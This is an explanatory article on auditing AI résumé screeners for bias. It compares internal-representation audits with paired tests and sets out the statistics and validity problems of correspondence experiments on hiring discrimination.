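# Testing AI models for bias: internal-representation audits compared with paired-testing experiments

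## What the two kinds of audit measure

A bias audit checks whether an AI model treats people differently because of their race, gender, disability or other group membership. Auditors check language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, in two main ways. In a paired test, the auditor gives the model two cases that are identical except for a signal of group membership, such as a name, and compares the decisions. In an internal-representation audit (internal audit for short), the auditor examines the numbers the model computes while processing a case and looks for changes that go with group membership. Paired tests come from economics and sociology, where researchers have long sent fictitious job applications to real employers. Internal audits come from interpretability, the study of how neural networks work inside. The two methods sometimes give different results for the same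 model.

Suppose an employer has several thousand applications for a technical job and could use a language model for the first round of screening. The employer would give the model the job title and one résumé at a time, and ask for a Yes or No on whether the applicant should get an interview. A human would probably never see the applicants who got a No. Before deploying the system, the employer has to decide whether it is fair enough. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, built a similar screener for research, using 111 real résumés from information technology.

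### A paired test of the screener

The employer removes the names from real résumés and makes two copies of each. One copy gets a name that readers tend to associate with White applicants, and the other gets a name they tend to associate with Black applicants. The two copies are otherwise identical, with the same work history, education and skills. The employer runs each copy through the model separately and counts the answers.

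Suppose the model answers Yes to 520 of the White-named copies of 1,000 résumés and 490 of the Black-named copies. The decision gap is three percentage points. Only the names differed, so they caused the gap unless it arose by chance, which a statistical test for matched pairs can assess. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) describes the method as the classic labour-market experiment with the matching algorithm in place of the employer. An employer can run the test without knowing how the model works, even on a commercial model that it can reach only through the internet.

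Software also makes the test easy to repeat. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested fourteen models on more than 24,000 paired postings each. Every model from 2024 or later showed either no race gap or a gap of at most three points in favour of Black applicants. On gender, these models either favoured women or showed no gap. For *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026), Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, varying pronouns, affiliations and gender-coded descriptions as well as names, and had models estimate a salary for each version. The male version received the higher estimate in all ten combinations of model and evaluator role, by 0.98% to 2.82%.

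Both results can be right. A model may recommend women for interviews slightly more often than men and still suggest lower pay for them. A paired test measures the effect of a particular cue on a particular output, so an employer who has tested only interview decisions doesn't yet know whether the model's pay recommendations are biased.

### An internal audit of the screener

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen, and each layer updates every token's list using the lists for the tokens before it. These lists are the model's activations. By the later layers, the list for the prompt's last token contains information from the whole résumé and the question about it. The model uses that list to score every token it could write next. The screener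 uses only the scores for Yes and No, and in the simplest set-up its answer is the one with the higher score.

Each list of numbers is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Researchers have found that many concepts vary along a line in this space, which they call a direction. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, looked for a direction for expertise. They gave models sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" and, for contrast, sentences such as "I'm just starting to learn about this topic". They averaged the activations over each set and subtracted the novice average from the expert average. The difference is a vector, **e**. For a new text with activations **h**, the expertise score is

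E = **h** · **e** / ‖**e**‖

that is, how far **h** extends along the expertise direction. A higher score means that the model's activations look more like those for the expert sentences.

To audit the screener this way, the employer would run the same pairs of résumés through the model and record E for each copy, whatever the model answers. If the White-named copies scored higher, the model would be representing equally qualified people as unequally competent. The employer could then test whether the model uses the direction by adding it to the activations (steering) or neutralising it (erasure) and checking whether the answers change. These steps require access to the activations, which a company renting a commercial model usually lacks.

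Two different names produce different activations from the first layer because they are different words. Every model that processes names therefore has some internal difference between them, and the auditor has to say which differences count as bias. Fuentes and Mueller count it as bias when gender, race or socioeconomic status alters the model's representation of what a person can do. Karvonen and Marks worked with directions for race and gender themselves. Encoding "this applicant is probably a woman" is much less objectionable than encoding "this applicant is probably less competent", and evidence of the first is only weak evidence of the second.

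### Four findings that go by the name of bias

People use the word "bias" for at least four different findings about a system like the screener.

- An *internal difference* is a difference in activations: the competence score, say, changes with the name.
- An *elicited association* is a link between a group and a trait that the model states when a prompt forces it to. It is an output, although writers often call it "latent" or "implicit".
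- A *decision gap* is a difference between two groups in the rate or score of favourable decisions, with all else held equal.
- *Adverse impact* is a markedly lower selection rate for one group among real applicants, whatever the cause.

US employment law calls the last two concerns disparate treatment and adverse impact. The federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) distinguishes them in its guidance *Assessing Adverse Impact in Software Algorithms and Artificial Intelligence*. Disparate treatment is intentional discrimination. Adverse impact arises when a neutral procedure disproportionately excludes a group and the employer cannot show that the procedure is job related and necessary to the business. Intent is hard to ascribe to a model, but a paired test can show the core of disparate treatment, which is that a person fared differently because of group membership. Predictive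 accuracy does not excuse disparate treatment, since EEOC's *29 CFR 1607.11* (2016) bars an employer from imposing even a validated test on one group while sparing others.

Under a rule of thumb in the EEOC's *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978), a selection rate below four-fifths of the rate for the most successful group generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. In June 2026 the Justice Department issued an opinion that the commission's disparate-impact guidelines are unconstitutional, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that a proposal to rescind them has gone to the White House for review. Liability for disparate impact would outlast the guidelines, according to Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026). The four-fifths ratio would also remain a useful measurement if they were rescinded.

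The four findings can come apart, and researchers have documented several of the combinations.

The best-documented mismatch is an elicited association without a decision gap. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) gave eight models Chilean surnames and had them spread 100 probability points over levels of social status, such as the prestige of the person's likely university. Gemini 3.6 Flash put 62 more points on high status for elite-coded surnames than for common ones. When it scored candidate profiles that were identical except for the surname, the average difference was a hundredth of a point. Five of the eight models passed an equivalence test, meaning that any effect of the surname was smaller than a margin fixed in advance. Llama 4 Maverick had one of the weakest associations, at 7 points, but the largest decision effect relative to the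 spread of its scores. That effect was also small, but it suggests that a weak association does not guarantee even-handed decisions.

Internal differences can also appear without a visible difference in output. Fuentes and Mueller had three models answer career questions from users who mentioned their race, gender or income. The expertise score varied with race and gender, but the reading level of the answers mostly did not. This evidence is suggestive at best. Reading level is a crude measure that could miss condescension in an answer that uses long words. Fuentes and Mueller also describe the internal shifts in their text, but report no significant differences by gender or race in the caption to their main plot.

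The reverse case, a decision gap with no internal difference, is impossible because the model computes its answer from its activations. But auditors measure only the directions they have thought to look for. In one of the models, Llama-3-8B, rejected candidates often had *higher* expertise scores than accepted ones, and steering along directions for adaptability and collaboration changed its hiring decisions. An auditor who measured only expertise in that model could easily miss a gap that arose through another direction.

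Adverse impact can occur without any of the other three. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied real applications screened by pymetrics, a vendor whose algorithms score how applicants play online games. They found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.62% of the positions with enough data to assess. Swapping the names on the applications would not change the game scores, so the decision gap would be exactly zero. The employer's résumé screener could also produce adverse impact without a decision gap if, for instance, it favoured unbroken employment and one group of applicants had more career breaks.

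A decision gap can likewise exist without adverse impact. If the two groups of real applicants were equally qualified and the screener passed them at the rates in the example above, 52% and 49%, the ratio of the two rates would be 0.94. That is well above the four-fifths threshold, even though about thirty people in every thousand would have lost an interview because of their names.

### Where the two audits disagree

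With both audits in hand, the employer faces one of four results.

| | Paired test finds no gap | Paired test finds a gap |
|---|---|---|
| **Internal audit finds no difference** | Both audits clear the model | The cue changes decisions by a route that the internal audit missed |
| **Internal audit finds a difference** | The model encodes the groups differently, but its tested decisions do not show it | Both audits point to bias |

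The bottom-right cell is the least disputed. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) provides an example. Across the study's models that had been through alignment training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, female candidates were selected 13% more often than otherwise identical men, and Black candidates 8% more often than White ones. Disabled candidates were selected 6% less often. In one of these models, Olmo-3-32B, the same training shifted the final-layer contribution of gender and race towards hiring and that of disability away from it. These shifts match the direction of the selection gaps, but some agreement was expected because the internal measure tracks each attribute's contribution to the hiring decision itself.

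In the top-right cell, few would advise the employer to ignore the gap. The disagreement is about whether to put much trust in an internal audit that finds nothing, since such audits can miss an effect on decisions.

The main dispute is over the bottom-left cell. If the screener treats paired résumés alike, an internal difference may be harmless knowledge that the model never uses, or a fault that the test did not trigger. Karvonen and Marks give some reason to worry about the second possibility. With a simple prompt, Mistral Small 24B showed a race gap of about 2 points. When they added a company's name, location and culture description, the gap rose to 11 points in favour of Black candidates, despite instructions not to discriminate. So a model's place in the table can depend on the prompt, and a clean paired test covers only the conditions the auditor tried.

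Even the top-left cell, where Fuentes and Mueller's own hiring experiment belongs, is open to challenge. Their main text presents the experiment as another case of hidden internal differences, but their appendix reports no significant differences between groups in either hiring rates or expertise scores. Gemma-2-9B, for example, answered Yes for 78% of the résumés with Black women's names and 80% of those with White men's names. With 111 résumés, the margin of error on each rate was nearly eight points, so the experiment could have missed a modest gap. A larger sample would not solve the pymetrics problem, because neither audit looks at who actually applies and who gets through.

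People disagree about how the employer should decide. Advocates of paired tests hold that a model is fair enough if changing the cue does not change its decisions. Advocates of internal audits hold that test decisions are too narrow a sample, and that the employer should also know what the model encodes about applicants and whether the model could act on that information. A third view is that the system should be judged by its results for real applicants, regardless of the findings of either audit.

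## How a correspondence experiment measures discrimination

In a correspondence experiment, researchers send fictitious written applications to real vacancies, vary the applicant's apparent race or gender at random, and count the replies. Studies of real applicants have long had difficulty separating discrimination from the effects of other differences between applicants, and random assignment avoids this problem.

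### Why regressions on real applicants fall short

Suppose an employer calls back 10% of its White applicants and 7% of its Black applicants. Discrimination could explain the difference, but so could differences in experience, education or anything else the employer cares about. The usual remedy is regression, which compares people who are alike on the characteristics in the data. In its simplest form, a researcher fits

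callback = α + β · Black + γ · qualifications + error

and reads β as the effect of race. That reading is correct only if the data include every characteristic that both influences the employer and differs between the groups. If the data lack one such characteristic, *u*, the regression instead estimates

β + (effect of *u* on callbacks) × (difference in *u* between Black and White applicants with the same recorded qualifications).

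The extra term can be positive or negative, so the regression may overstate or understate discrimination, and the researcher can't tell which. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, point out that employers know far more about applicants than researchers do, so two workers who look the same in a survey may look quite different to a recruiter.

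A wage regression can't show how an employer would have treated a Black man had he appeared to be White, and its results can depend heavily on the choice of controls. Pager (2007), in *The Use of Field Experiments for Studies of Employment Discrimination*, describes a regression by Neal and Johnson in which scores on a cognitive test accounted for three quarters of the Black-White wage gap among young American men. The economist James Heckman concluded that most of the earnings gap came from differences in skill and called discrimination "the problem of an earlier era". Researchers can't simply ask employers either, because employers have good reason not to admit to discriminating.

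The researcher writes everything the employer will read in a fictitious application and chooses the applicant's name at random, so no unrecorded qualification can differ systematically between the groups. The employer may still infer things from the name, such as education or social class, but those inferences are part of the effect the experiment measures.

### From actors to paper applicants

The earliest tests were done in person. According to Riach and Rich (2002), in *Field Experiments of Discrimination in the Market Place*, the British researcher W. W. Daniel sent actors to apply for jobs and housing in England in the late 1960s. The applicants they played had equivalent qualifications but different ethnic backgrounds. Researchers in the United States later ran similar audits, matching testers on height, weight, age and style of dress and coaching them for days so that they would interview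 alike.

Critics doubted that any amount of coaching could make two people equivalent. The testers also knew the study's purpose, and a tester who expected discrimination might unintentionally interview in a way that produced it. The sociologist Robin Ward raised such objections as early as 1969. Heckman and Peter Siegelman later described researchers' inability to defend their matching criteria as the method's "Achilles heel". In-person audits were also expensive, so most used few pairs of testers, and one badly matched pair could distort the results.

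In 1969, Roger Jowell and Patricia Prescott-Clarke sent matched written applications to British employers instead of using testers. Their experiment, the first of its kind, covered only 32 white-collar vacancies in Birmingham, according to IZA World of Labor's *Correspondence testing studies*, an overview of the method. White applicants were more than twice as likely as Asian applicants to get an interview, but only 13% more likely than West Indian applicants. With such a small sample, a few different replies would have changed those figures considerably. Researchers can now apply online, and one study of ethnic discrimination in China used more than 21,000 résumés.

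In-person audits are still useful alongside written tests. Many low-wage employers expect people to apply in person, and Pager notes that a mailed résumé for a busboy job would look odd. An in-person audit can also follow an applicant through the interview to a job offer, while a written test normally ends with the invitation to interview.

### Designing the experiment

The researcher first needs base résumés that are realistic and suit the advertised jobs. Bertrand and Mullainathan started with résumés that job seekers in Boston and Chicago had posted online. They removed the names and contact details, then adapted each city's résumés for employers in the other by replacing schools and past employers with local equivalents.

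Next, the researcher chooses a cue. Nobody can randomly assign a person's race, so experimenters vary *apparent* race, a distinction that the National Research Council's *Measuring Racial Discrimination* (2004) emphasises. Bertrand and Mullainathan used names. They searched Massachusetts birth certificates for first names that were much more common among White babies or among Black babies, then asked people in public places in Chicago what race they associated with each name. They dropped Maurice and Jerome, which were distinctively Black in the birth records but which many respondents did not associate with Black people. They also chose not to signal race through membership of a minority organisation, because an affiliation may convey more than race. Names may do so too, though to a lesser extent, and some employers may not notice them at all.

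The researcher then assigns the cue to the résumés at random. A human recruiter who received two copies of one résumé under different names would become suspicious, so the two résumés have to be equivalent but not identical. Random assignment stops the differences between them from biasing the result. If one résumé is slightly better, it carries the White name for about half of the employers and the Black name for the rest, so its advantage cancels out on average.

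Some researchers send a matched pair of applications to each vacancy, and others send a single application and compare employers who received different cues. A pair lets the researcher compare two replies from the same employer, which makes the estimate more precise. Single applications attract less suspicion but require more vacancies. Lahey and Beasley (2016), in *Technical Aspects of Correspondence Studies*, discuss this choice, sample size, and clustering, which adjusts for the similarity between replies from the same employer.

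The outcome is usually a callback, meaning an invitation to interview or some other attempt to reach the applicant. Let Y(W) be 1 if an employer would call back an application with a White-associated name and 0 if not, and let Y(B) be the same for that application with a Black-associated name. The experiment estimates

Δ = average of Y(W) − Y(B)

over the vacancies in the study. It never observes both quantities for exactly the same application and employer, but random assignment makes the difference in callback rates an unbiased estimate of the average.

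Δ is the effect of a cue at one stage of one hiring process. It does not cover job offers, pay or promotion. It may also differ from the discrimination that workers typically face, because they do not apply to employers at random. Heckman argued that the effect of discrimination in a market depends on the behaviour of the firms where minority workers end up, which may not be the firms that discriminate most.

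Δ also does not identify the employer's reasons. A recruiter may dislike Black applicants, or may assume that they are less productive on average, which economists call statistical discrimination. The distinction matters less to a regulator than to an economist, because US law generally treats both as disparate treatment, as Kline, Rose and Walters explain in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022).

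### A worked example

Suppose a researcher sends 1,000 matched pairs to 1,000 employers, one pair each, with these results.

| | Employer calls Black-named applicant | Employer does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Employer calls White-named applicant** | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| **Employer does not** | 15 | 885 | 900 |
| **Total** | 75 | 925 | 1,000 |

The callback rate is 10.0% (100/1,000) for the White-named applicants and 7.5% (75/1,000) for the Black-named applicants. The decision gap is 2.5 percentage points, and the ratio of the rates is 0.75. The four-fifths rule does not apply to that ratio because the applicants are fictitious.

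The 60 employers who called both applicants and the 885 who called neither contribute nothing to the gap. It comes entirely from the 55 split pairs, in which the employer called only one. With *b* = 40 pairs favouring the White name, *c* = 15 favouring the Black name and *n* = 1,000 pairs in all,

gap = (*b* − *c*)/*n* = 25/1,000 = 2.5 points

standard error = √[(*b* + *c*) − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*] / *n* = √54.4 / 1,000 ≈ 0.74 points.

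The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the gap, from about 1.1 to 3.9 points. The data are therefore good evidence of a gap, but its size remains quite uncertain.

McNemar's test, the standard test for matched yes-or-no outcomes, uses only the split pairs. If the name made no difference, each split pair would be equally likely to favour either applicant, like the toss of a fair coin. The test statistic is

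χ² = (*b* − *c*)²/(*b* + *c*) = 25²/55 ≈ 11.4.

Values above 3.84 are significant at the usual 5% level. In 55 tosses of a fair coin, a split at least as uneven as 40 to 15 would occur only about once in a thousand tries.

Pairing makes the estimate much more precise here, because employers who call back one applicant tend to call back the other, and a paired analysis removes that shared variation. If the researcher had instead sent one application to each of 2,000 employers and found the same two callback rates, the interval would have run from roughly zero to 5.0 points.

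A Swedish experiment described by IZA World of Labor shows the same calculation with real data. The researchers applied to 1,552 jobs as both Erik Johansson and Mohammed Said. Employers invited both applicants in 239 cases, only Erik in 217, only Mohammed in 66 and neither in 1,030. The callback rates were 29% for Erik and 20% for Mohammed, a gap of 9.7 points, and McNemar's statistic is about 81. If the researchers had counted only the 522 employers who invited at least one applicant, the gap would have been 29 points. Both gaps are correct, but a reader who compares studies without checking their denominators can be badly misled. Riach and Rich urge researchers to publish all four counts.

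### Two American experiments

Between July 2001 and May 2002, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago for jobs in sales, administration, clerical work and customer service. They usually sent each employer four résumés, two of higher quality and two of lower quality. At each quality level, one résumé had a White-associated name and the other a Black-associated name. Employers called back 9.65% of the 2,435 applications with White names and 6.45% of the 2,435 with Black names, so applications with White names received 50% more callbacks, a gap of 3.2 percentage points. A White name raised an applicant's chance of a callback by as much as about eight more years of experience would have.

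Most employers treated the two groups equally, mainly because 83% of all employers called nobody. About 8.4% favoured the White applicants and 3.5% favoured the Black applicants. The researchers used a test similar to McNemar's to check whether those two shares were equal, and firmly rejected that hypothesis. The gap was no smaller among employers who described themselves as "Equal Opportunity Employers".

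Bertrand and Mullainathan also report that a better résumé helped applicants with White names more than those with Black names. Callbacks rose from 8.5% to 10.8% for White names and from 6.2% to 6.7% for Black names. This evidence is much weaker than the evidence for the overall gap, because the two increases differ by only 1.8 points and chance could easily produce that difference in a sample of this size.

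Researchers can't tell from an average gap whether most employers discriminate a little or a few discriminate a lot. Kline, Rose and Walters designed a much larger experiment to find out. They chose 108 large US companies and sampled up to 125 entry-level vacancies per company, each in a different county. They aimed to send four pairs of applications to each vacancy. One applicant in each pair had a distinctively White name and the other a distinctively Black name. The researchers also randomly varied gender, age and other characteristics. They sent about 84,000 applications in all.

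Companies contacted about 25% of the White-named applicants and 23% of the Black-named applicants within 30 days. The gap averaged 2.1 percentage points after adjustment for other characteristics, but it varied widely between companies. The researchers estimated that the fifth of companies with the largest gaps accounted for 46% of the contacts that Black applicants lost, while the fifth with the smallest gaps accounted for less than 5%. Gaps were especially large among car dealers and related businesses, and tended to be smaller at companies that handled recruitment centrally. The software vendor behind a company's hiring website made little difference, which suggests that screening algorithms did not explain why some companies discriminated more than others.

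Men and women had almost identical contact rates overall, but the gender gap varied more between companies than the racial gap did. Some companies favoured men and others favoured women. These preferences roughly cancelled out, so a researcher who looked only at the overall rates would have missed both kinds of discrimination.

Kline and colleagues then asked which individual companies they could identify with confidence. Testing 108 companies separately will flag some by chance, so they limited the false discovery rate, the expected proportion of flagged companies that have no real gap, to 5%. They flagged 23 companies for discrimination against Black applicants, and on average about one of these would be a false alarm. Eight of the 23 were federal contractors, although contractors as a group had smaller gaps than other companies. For gender, the same procedure identified only one company,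 a clothing retailer that favoured women.

### Why a few applications rarely convict one employer

The experiment could identify individual companies that discriminate because it sent each one up to 1,000 applications. Most correspondence experiments send each employer between one and four. That is enough to estimate average discrimination across thousands of employers, because chance differences in replies favour each group about equally often and largely cancel out. With so few applications to a single employer, those differences can't be distinguished from discrimination.

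Suppose an employer receives equivalent applications from two White-named and two Black-named applicants and calls back only the two White-named ones. An even-handed employer who called two of the four would be equally likely to choose any of six pairs, so this result would arise by chance one time in six. It is therefore not statistically significant by conventional standards. With five applicants from each group, an even-handed employer who called five would choose all the White-named ones only once in 252 times.

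Kline and Walters (2021), in *Reasonable Doubt*, combine each employer's replies with the pattern across all the employers in an experiment. They use Bayes' rule, which in this case gives

P(discriminates | 2 White, 0 Black) = P(2 White, 0 Black | discriminates) × P(discriminates) / P(2 White, 0 Black).

Even a lopsided result is probably luck if hardly any employers discriminate, but it is much stronger evidence of discrimination if many do. The researchers cannot observe the share of employers that discriminate, so they use the pattern of callbacks across the whole experiment to work out a minimum.

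Kline and Walters estimated in a 2020 working paper that employers discriminated against Black applicants in at least 13% of the jobs in Bertrand and Mullainathan's data. Among jobs where the employer called both White applicants and neither Black applicant, the share was at least 72%. The corresponding minimum in newer data on college graduates was 85%, but a simpler model of those data put the share at 62%. The estimated probability that a particular employer discriminates therefore depends partly on what the analyst assumes about other employers.

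Kline and Walters also calculated what would happen if a regulator investigated only jobs with at least an 80% probability of discrimination. With two pairs of applications per job, the regulator would catch almost none of the jobs where discrimination occurred. With five pairs, it would catch only about 7.5% of them, while wrongly investigating fewer than 0.2% of the jobs where there was no discrimination.

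In the Swedish experiment, 66 employers invited only Mohammed Said, and all the recruiters belonged to the ethnic majority. Some may have preferred him, but others may have overlooked Erik Johansson's application. Similar accidents must account for some of the 217 cases in which only Erik was invited, and nobody can tell from one employer's reply which ones. IZA World of Labor concludes that courts should not treat a correspondence test as the only evidence against a particular firm.

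### Results across countries and over time

Researchers have found hiring discrimination with this method in North America, Europe, Australia, Asia and Latin America. By 2002, Riach and Rich could draw on field experiments from ten countries, several of which had measured rates of discrimination against non-White applicants above 25%. Ranking countries by these rates is risky because researchers choose different occupations to study, and that choice can change the measured rate even within one country. In the Swedish experiment, discrimination was much more severe in low- and medium-skilled jobs than in high-skilled ones.

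Kline and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Lincoln Quillian and colleagues (2017) that pooled the results of earlier US studies. It found that White applicants typically received 36% more callbacks than Black applicants in recent experiments, and it found no decline in discrimination against Black applicants since 1989.

Newer experiments show a smaller improvement in percentage points than in relative terms. The gap in callback rates between White-named and Black-named applicants fell from 3.2 percentage points in Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment to 2.1 in the later experiment at the 108 large companies. In relative terms, White-named applicants received 50% more callbacks than Black-named applicants in the earlier experiment and only 9% more in the later one. The relative gap shrank so much mainly because the later applicants were far more successful overall. Companies contacted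 23% of the Black-named applicants in the later experiment, compared with 6.45% in the earlier one.

Two other experiments from the 2010s found gaps of 2.6 and 2.4 percentage points, equal to 17% and 23% of the callback rate for Black applicants. The percentage-point gaps were fairly similar across these four American experiments, but the relative gaps varied more than fivefold. The modest fall in points may not reflect a change over time, because the 108 companies were among the largest in the country and a Canadian experiment found less severe discrimination at larger firms.

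## Threats to the validity of correspondence experiments

Correspondence experiments assign names to applications at random, so only the names or chance can explain a gap in callbacks. Researchers need further assumptions to conclude that the gap measures racial discrimination and that real applicants would face a similar one. Critics have found several ways these assumptions can fail. Researchers can remedy most of these problems, but some remedies create new ones.

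### Equal averages, unequal spread

Heckman and Siegelman published the most damaging statistical criticism in 1993. Two groups with equivalent résumés can receive different callback rates even if employers think the groups are equally good on average in everything a résumé omits, such as reliability. This can happen if employers believe that one group varies more than the other in those qualities. *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies* (Neumark, 2012) sets out the argument formally and proposes a correction.

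Let *q* be the quality shown on the résumé and *u* the employer's guess about everything else. The employer calls the applicant back if *q* + *u* exceeds a hiring bar, *c*. If *u* follows a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ, then

P(callback) = Φ((*q* − *c*)/σ),

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. Consider one group with a standard deviation of 1 and another with 1.5. Employers hold both groups to the same bar.

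| | Callback rate, standard deviation 1 | Callback rate, standard deviation 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| **Bar one unit above the résumé's quality** | 15.9% | 25.2% |
| **Bar one unit below the résumé's quality** | 84.1% | 74.8% |

When a résumé falls below the employer's standard, the applicant deserves an interview only if the qualities it omits are unusually good, which is more common in the more varied group. When a résumé exceeds the standard, the applicant deserves an interview unless those qualities are unusually poor, which is also more common in the more varied group. A researcher who sent only weak résumés would therefore find a gap of about nine points against the less varied group, while one who sent only strong résumés to the same employers would find a gap of about nine points in its favour.

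Employers never learn the qualities that a fictitious résumé omits, so the model has to include some reason why they reach different decisions about the same résumé. Neumark suggests that each employer may make a random error in guessing these qualities, with larger errors for the group whose members vary more. The criticism depends on this or a similar assumption.

Most job experiments produce callback rates well below 50%, which in this model means the bar is above the quality of the résumés. The bias therefore favours whichever group has the larger spread. Heckman suggested that a larger spread among White applicants could explain the gaps that researchers had attributed to discrimination. Other economists have argued that the spread is probably larger among Black applicants, in which case the experiments would understate discrimination.

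### Neumark's correction

Neumark's solution is to vary the applicants' qualifications as well as their names. If employers' guesses about a group vary widely, a better résumé makes less difference to that group's chance of a callback. Researchers can therefore use the effect of qualifications in each group to learn about the spread of employers' guesses.

The statistical model is a probit, which turns a score into a probability using Φ, with a separate spread for each group:

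P(callback | White) = Φ(β*X* − *c*)

P(callback | Black) = Φ((β*X* + γ − *c*)/σ).

Here *X* is a qualification, β is its effect on perceived productivity, and σ is the spread for Black applicants relative to White applicants. The goal is to estimate γ, the amount by which employers mark down a Black applicant. An ordinary probit assumes that σ is 1, so its estimate of γ includes the effect of any difference in spread.

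Suppose a qualification raises the score by 0.25 for White applicants and 0.20 for Black applicants. The ratio gives σ = 0.25/0.20 = 1.25. If the scores without the qualification are −1.30 and −1.40, then *c* = 1.30 and (γ − 1.30)/1.25 = −1.40, so γ = −0.45. The callback rates are 9.7% and 8.1%, a gap of 1.6 points. If the spreads were equal, the rate for Black applicants would be 4.0% and the gap 5.7 points, so the larger spread for Black applicants hides most of the penalty.

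The calculation works only if β is the same for both groups, meaning that the qualification adds equally to an employer's estimate of any applicant. That assumption fails if, for example, employers discriminate mainly against highly educated Black applicants, or think that Black applicants' schools are worse. Researchers can reduce the second problem by holding the applicant's neighbourhood constant. They can also test the assumption by varying several qualifications. If the groups differ only in the spread of their omitted qualities, the ratio of a qualification's effect for Black applicants to its effect for White applicants should be the same for every qualification. Passing this test makes the assumption more plausible but does not prove it. The method also assumes that the omitted qualities follow a bell curve.

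Neumark applied the correction to Bertrand and Mullainathan's data, which suit it because the experiment used résumés of two quality levels. An ordinary probit gave a racial gap in callback rates of 3.0 percentage points. In the corrected model, the markdown alone lowered the callback rate for Black applicants by 5.4 to 8.6 points, depending on the specification, while a larger spread raised it by 2.8 to 6.2 points. Neumark concluded that the original experiment had understated discrimination.

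The evidence for that conclusion is weak. The estimated spread was 15% to 37% larger for Black applicants, but none of these differences was statistically significant. Only one of the four estimates of the markdown was significant at the 5% level. All four markdown estimates became significant when Neumark kept only the qualifications with larger estimated effects for White applicants, but this selection raises the estimated spread for Black applicants. The safer conclusion is that unequal spread does not explain the gap in these data.

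The correction weakens the findings of some other experiments. Neumark and Rich, in *Do Field Experiments on Labor and Housing Markets Overstate Discrimination?* (2019), applied it to ten experiments that had the necessary data, six on jobs and four on rental housing. The housing results held, but just over half of the labour-market estimates fell to near zero, lost statistical significance or changed sign. Some of this is expected, because estimating the spread as well as the markdown makes the results less precise. An estimate that loses significance is also not evidence that employers treat applicants equally. Even so, the near-unanimous findings of hiring discrimination are less secure than they look.

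It is also debatable whether a gap that comes from unequal spread should count as discrimination. Neumark gives two reasons for separating it from the markdown. The first is that, to Neumark's knowledge, legal scholars have not treated assumptions about a group's variability as discriminatory. This is not very convincing, since an applicant who loses an interview because of such an assumption still loses it because of group membership. The second, better reason is that the size and even the direction of such a gap depend on the résumés the researcher happened to write. Most experiments use résumés within a narrow band of quality, so the gap they measure may not apply to the wider range of real applicants.

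Researchers can avoid this problem by using résumés of deliberately different quality, which Neumark's correction requires anyway. They have had reasons not to, because weak résumés get few callbacks, which makes a gap harder to detect, and employers may ignore very strong ones, expecting those applicants to get better offers elsewhere.

### When one application affects another

Matched pairs make an experiment more precise, but they put the fictitious applicants in competition with each other. An employer with one interview slot who prefers the White-named applicant may reject a Black-named applicant who would otherwise have been invited. The experiment then overstates how much the name would affect an applicant who applied alone. The distortion is largest when few real people have applied.

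Applications can also help each other. An employer who sees a strong application may decide that the whole pool is worth interviewing, while one who sees a weak application may advertise again elsewhere. Phillips (2019), in *Do Comparisons of Fictional Applicants Measure Discrimination When Search Externalities are Present?*, tested for these effects with data from existing experiments. In some of them, researchers had assigned details such as work experience independently to each applicant, so the quality of an applicant's competitors varied at random. Applicants with better competitors received more callbacks. In the seven experiments pooled in Phillips's 2017 draft, improving one application raised the response to the others by 31% of the increase for the improved one.

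This kind of spillover hides discrimination. Let β be the effect of a Black-associated name on the applicant's own chance of a callback, and δβ its effect on the other applicant in the pair. The Black-named applicant's chance changes by β and the White-named applicant's by δβ, so the experiment measures

β − δβ = β(1 − δ).

If δ is 0.2, a true gap of five points appears as four. Phillips found that, under one reasonable set of assumptions, correcting for the spillovers increased measured discrimination by 30% on average. One of those assumptions is that the effect of a name spills over in the same proportion as the effects of other details. This is hard to check because, in a matched design, one applicant's name determines the other's.

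Researchers can avoid the problem by sending one application to each vacancy, or by choosing each applicant's name independently of the others. Names are then no longer balanced within each vacancy, which reduces precision, but in Phillips's simulations this loss was small compared with the bias removed. The résumé screener described earlier does not have this problem because it processes each résumé separately.

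Sending a recipient more than one application also increases the risk that they notice the experiment. Balfe, Button and colleagues (2021), in *Infrequent Identity Signals and Detection Risks in Audit Correspondence Studies*, point out that this risk is greatest for groups the recipient rarely hears from. Two messages in one week from members of a very small minority may look odd, while two from people called Emily and Greg would not. In their experiment, sending more than one message from an uncommon minority group led to detection and made discrimination look smaller than it was. The simplest remedy is again to send each recipient only one message. Language models may also recognise tests, though for different reasons.

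### What a name tells an employer

A name is a useful cue only if employers associate it with the intended group. In *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?*, Gaddis (2017) found 89 correspondence experiments that had used names to signal race. Fewer than one in five had tested how people perceived the names, and more than a third had reused names from Bertrand and Mullainathan or a popular book.

Gaddis then asked 7,881 Americans what race or ethnicity they associated with various names. Respondents identified the Black-associated first names as Black 75% of the time when they saw no surname, 83% of the time with a surname common among Black Americans, and 67% of the time with one common among White Americans. Recognition also varied by first name. More than 95% of respondents identified DaShawn and Jamal as Black when the surname matched, but fewer than 65% did so for Bria and Sade.

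Correspondence experiments understate discrimination when employers don't recognise the race a name is meant to signal. If employers treat the people they recognise as Black four points worse but recognise only three quarters of them, the measured gap will be three points. Gaddis describes three experiments from about the same time that asked similar questions in many of the same cities but reached different conclusions about race. The one that found no discrimination had combined generic or White-associated first names with Black-associated surnames. The experiments also differed in other ways, so the names are only a possible explanation.

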